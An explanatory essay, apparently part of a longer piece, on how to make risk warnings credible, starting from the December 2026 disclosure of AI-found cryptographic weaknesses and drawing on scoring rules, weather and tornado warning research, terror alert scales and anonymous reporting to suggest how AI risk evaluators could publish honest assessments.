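In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had cryptographic findings that they would not publish. The public first heard of them from the US National Security Agency (NSA). On 2 December, the agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. It reported that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum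 Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the press release, in which the agency wrote of "a significant threat". On the same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said jointly that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

The two statements are compatible, because an adversary can store encrypted messages today and read them years later. But neither named the affected algorithms, so people looked for hints elsewhere. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and that "it's a big deal". Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reports that Prince told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most common methods. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, writes that Prince then walked this back and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

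Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave the first outside confirmation on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", and said there was no immediate threat. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse wouldn't identify the algorithms or the discoverers.

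Two days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and were withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses didn't affect the US post-quantum standards and weren't an immediate threat to the public.

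The NCSC's confirmation makes the companies' claim much easier to believe, since the agency has no AI model to sell. But the agency learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse didn't explain how anyone had checked it. The NCSC also had its own reason to stress the danger. It already wanted organisations to move their highest-priority systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse used the discovery to argue that its deadlines "aren't optional". His reassurance is therefore more credible than his call for urgency. The agency also left its timetable unchanged, as one would expect if it saw no emergency.

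The companies backed their statement by moving up the date for switching their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Meeting the earlier date will be a burden on them, and customers should be able to check whether they do.

The public still got a confusing picture. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Bitcoin plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Anthropic had added to the confusion by publishing an unrelated theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards on 30 November, and Whitehouse had to explain that the secret discovery was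 a different one.

The first announcement could have avoided some of this confusion, without revealing any methods, by including what the companies wrote on 5 December about who found the weaknesses, what they didn't affect and how urgent they were. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, also wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. They could explain the danger better than officials, but each extra person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely.

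Companies that keep a report secret can also let readers check it later. They could publish a digital fingerprint of the full report, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but would no longer match if anyone changed a word. Once the report was safe to release, readers could compare it with the public warning to see whether the companies had exaggerated.

Whoever confirms a secret must be free to deliver bad news, as METR was when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

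### Penalties that work in both directions

Doubling the lying cost in Kartik's model roughly halves the exaggeration, and one way to raise that cost is to audit a random sample of reports. For example, if exaggerating is worth $1 million to a company and an auditor checks one report in five, a fine of more than $5 million makes exaggeration unprofitable on average.

But a penalty for overstatement alone rewards understatement. Suppose an evaluator publishes a probability that a model is dangerous, and that someone later establishes whether it was. A standard penalty, called the Brier score, is

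penalty = (published probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the model was dangerous and 0 if it wasn't. The table gives the average penalty for an evaluator who privately thinks the probability is 10 per cent, under this rule and under a rule that penalises her only when the model turns out to be harmless.

| Published probability | Penalty in both directions | Penalty only if harmless |
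|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| 25% | 0.113 | 0.056 |

An evaluator graded by the Brier score does best by publishing the probability she believes. A rule that penalizes only false alarms instead rewards her for reporting no danger, whatever she found. Public ridicule has the same effect if people ridicule evaluators for false alarms but not for missing a danger.

Scoring is slow to reveal exaggeration, however. An evaluator who publishes 25 per cent whenever she believes 10 will sometimes outscore an honest colleague by luck. If both assess the same models and 10 per cent of those are dangerous, the honest evaluator needs about 64 models to have a 98 per cent chance of scoring better. Scorers can detect exaggeration sooner by including many small forecasts, such as how a model will do on the next test or how many novices will finish a laboratory task.

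The warning also has to be specific enough to score against what happens. In August 2026 a group of companies predicted that AI models would carry out more, and more complicated, cyberattacks in the months ahead (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Almost any outcome would fit that prediction. The headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure "within two years". This warning has a deadline, but scoring it would still require deciding how much AI an attack must involve to count.

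Fixing the thresholds before testing stops evaluators from choosing a standard afterwards to get the verdict they want. Suppose an evaluator gives a harmless model five independent tests, each with a 10 per cent chance of a false positive. There is a 41 per cent chance that at least one result will look alarming. If one does, and she can still choose which test counts, she can support either verdict. Announcing a threshold in advance would also answer Mowshowitz's question about what higher number would have changed Anthropic's mind.

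A threshold can turn out to be badly chosen, as Anthropic's staff came to suspect about the one for their DNA test. Evaluators should be able to replace a bad threshold, but readers need to see the results under both the old and new thresholds and the reason for the change.

Penalties for lying could also change who decides when a developer's thresholds apply. Developers now largely decide this themselves, which economists call delegation. A regulator could instead ask the developer for a report and then decide. If lying carries no penalty, according to an earlier result that Kartik cites, asking for a report is better than delegation only when the two sides' interests are far enough apart. In Kartik's own main example, asking for a report can be better however close or far apart their interests are, as long as the penalty for lying is large enough.

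Fining people for honest mistakes would make them even more reluctant to warn of unlikely dangers. Auditors should therefore check whether what an evaluator published matches her own records, not whether she was right, since the published scores measure her accuracy.

### Probabilities instead of alarms

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) compared warning less often with giving people the probability as remedies for false alarms. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20 per cent. A computer aid advised the students, and the researchers varied the probability of freezing at which it recommended salting.

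| Aid recommended salt at | Recommendations | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Cost of following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 |

Raising the threshold from 10 to 40 per cent lowered the false-alarm ratio only from 68 to 53 per cent, and the aid then missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Students made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low. Slightly lowering the rate didn't significantly improve their compliance, but adding the probability of frost did, and also improved their decisions.

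Related experiments with the same task suggest giving the probability and the recommendation together, which worked best both there and in Bolton and Katok's game. Students who got only the recommendation mostly ignored it, even after the experimenters explained the cost-loss rule behind it. Students who got only the probability salted too rarely when the chance of frost was just above the threshold.

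*Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), a press release about the 2015 study carried by InsuranceNewsNet, stated that "the public" was more likely to trust and comply with warnings that included a probability. But the participants were undergraduates playing a game. They also learned after every decision whether it had frozen, and readers of AI warnings can't get that kind of feedback.

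*Lives Saved versus Time Lost* (Ugarov, 2023) estimates the value of adding probabilities to US tornado warnings. More than 1,000 people said what they would do at home if they received an ordinary warning or one that gave a probability. The paper combines their answers with data on how well sheltering protects people in different kinds of housing, and puts a dollar value on deaths, injuries and time. It estimates that replacing ordinary warnings with probabilistic ones would save $76 million to $139 million a year. By the same method, ordinary warnings are worth $96 million to $140 million a year.

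Most respondents would act at a probability of 20 per cent or less, whereas an ordinary warning implies about 35 per cent, so more people would respond to probabilistic warnings. People who would lose more by sheltering could wait until the risk was higher, so the total cost of lost time might fall even if people spent more hours sheltering.

These savings assume that people would do what they said they would do in a survey. Ugarov also counted looking for more information as a protective response, because earlier research found that most people take shelter once they know a tornado is close. The estimates also depend on the method. *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather* (Howard et al., 2021) estimated savings of $1.3 billion to $5.6 billion a year for businesses in the Dallas area alone, but it used a distribution of forecasts that Ugarov considers less consistent with forecasters'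 actual skill.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings*, Fields (2025) showed 347 people either traditional warnings or maps with shaded probabilities. The maps seemed more novel and dramatic, but people who saw the traditional warnings rated a tornado as more likely and more severe, and were more inclined to protect themselves. The maps may not have failed, though, because Fields's results suggest that they raised the perceived threat in the most dangerous areas and lowered it further away, which is what an accurate warning should do.

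Probabilities are harder to estimate for AI risks than for weather. A forecaster can base a 20 per cent chance of frost on records of thousands of similar nights, but an evaluator who gives a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous is mostly reporting her judgement. She should say so and give a range, or readers may mistake the figure for a measurement.

### Scales with room at the top

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a colour-coded terrorism alert with five levels: green, blue, yellow, orange and red. It never lowered the national alert to green or blue, and it used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain. The national alert was at yellow for most of the system's nine years. The alert for air travel stayed at orange from 2006 until the system ended, so travellers who heard that the level was orange learned nothing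 new.

The level crept upwards because an official who lowered it just before an attack would have taken the blame, while nobody would have lost their job for leaving it at yellow. The people who set hospital monitors face the same incentive.

In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded threat levels with two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for a credible, specific and impending one. Each alert would describe the threat in as much detail as secrecy allowed. It would also expire on a stated date unless the department renewed it, so officials no longer needed the courage to lower it. But the new threshold was so high that the department issued no alerts for more than four years. In December 2015 it added a bulletin for general threats that didn't meet the threshold.

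Developers of AI models could run into both problems. They should define the next level before any model reaches it, whether the top label fills up through exaggeration or honest judgements. They should also give each judgement an expiry date, so that someone has to review the evidence again. A scale with no maximum, such as METR's estimates in hours, avoids crowding at the top in principle, although METR has begun to run out of tasks that are hard enough.

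### Anonymous and joint warnings

Caviola and colleagues found that anonymity makes people more willing to warn. But readers of an anonymous warning can't tell whether the sender is an expert, has a grudge or gave anything up in order to speak.

Aviation's confidential reporting system is a good compromise between named and anonymous warnings. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others who see something unsafe have been able to report it to NASA. NASA's staff know who sent each report and can ask questions, but they remove identifying details before releasing it. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. A similar body for AI could confirm that a warning came from someone who had worked on the model, without naming them. Like NASA's reports, these warnings would show that a problem exists but not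 how common it is, because people choose what to report.

The signatories of a joint warning share the blame, and none of them has to go first. How much the warning should persuade readers depends on whether the signatories reached their views independently. Suppose a reader thinks a danger is 1 per cent likely, and that an expert is twice as likely to warn of it if it is real as if it isn't. One warning raises her estimate to 2 per cent. Ten warnings should raise it to 91 per cent if they are independent, but only to 2 per cent if nine of the experts are repeating the tenth.

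For the same reason, Anthropic's and OpenAI's separate discoveries of cryptographic weaknesses are better evidence than the eight technology companies' endorsement of the government's advice. Outsiders can't fully check that the discoveries were independent, because the two companies withheld the exact dates and didn't say whether they had found the same weaknesses.

An anonymous poll may be better than a letter or a leak. Each expert writes down a private probability before any discussion, and the organiser publishes the median and the spread. One exaggerator can't move the median much. If nine experts say 5 per cent and one says 90, the average is 13.5 per cent but the median is still 5. The poll can't correct a mistaken assumption that all the experts share, as the specialists who overestimated novices in the laboratory may have done.

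### The evaluator's report, rewritten

The fictional evaluator could publish only one number, so readers couldn't separate what she had measured from what she believed or wanted. Suppose her publisher now lets her write four short statements.

| Part | What she publishes |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Three of 20 novices with the model completed a harmless practice task, compared with two of 20 who had only the internet. An outside reviewer holds the full records and confirms that there were no other trials. |
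| Probability | There is about a 10 per cent chance (range 5 to 20) that the model would raise novices' success rate from 10 per cent to 25. This is mainly a judgement based on experience with similar models. |
| Recommendation | Delay the release until stronger filters are ready. The delay would cost 1 unit and could avert a loss of 20, so it is worthwhile above 5 per cent. |
| What would change the judgement | A trial with 70 novices in each group. If the group with the model has at least five more successes, the probability rises to about 50 per cent. If not, it falls to about 1 per cent and the recommendation lapses. |

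A reader who suspects exaggeration shouldn't discount all four parts equally. The measurement needs almost no discount, because the reviewer has the records, but it is weak evidence. Exactly three successes in 20 would occur about 13 per cent of the time if the model gave this much help, and about 19 per cent of the time if it gave none. The result should therefore lower a reader's estimate slightly, for example from 10 per cent to about 7. The evaluator's own figure must rest mostly on her experience, as she admits, and readers couldn't have learned that from a single published number.

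A reader who suspects an evaluator of exaggerating should discount her probability. If he thinks she inflates her probabilities by a factor of 2.5, he should treat a published 10 per cent as 4 per cent. He shouldn't also discount her recommendation, because that would correct for the same bias twice. Instead, he should reassess it using his own estimates of the costs. A regulator who thinks a delay would cost an eighth of the loss it could avert needs a probability above 12.5 per cent to justify it, so he could reject her advice to delay even if he fully accepted her 10 per cent estimate.

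The fourth part limits how long the suspicion matters. The trial is about nine times as likely to show at least five extra successes, the mark she set, if the model gives serious help as if it gives none. Both kinds of reader can update on the outcome and compare their new estimate with her 5 per cent threshold for delay.

| | Reader who trusts her | Reader who suspects her |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 10%: delay | 4%: release |
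| At least five more successes | 50%: delay | 27%: delay |
| Fewer than five more | 1%: release | 0.4%: release |

The two readers disagree about the release now but would agree after the trial, whatever the result. Someone still has to decide what to do in the months before then, and a journalist may still write that the risk is "up to 20 per cent". But the evaluator has told her readers in advance what result would show that she was too worried. If the trial falls short of the threshold she set and she keeps recommending delay without a new reason, even readers who trusted her should discount her next report.
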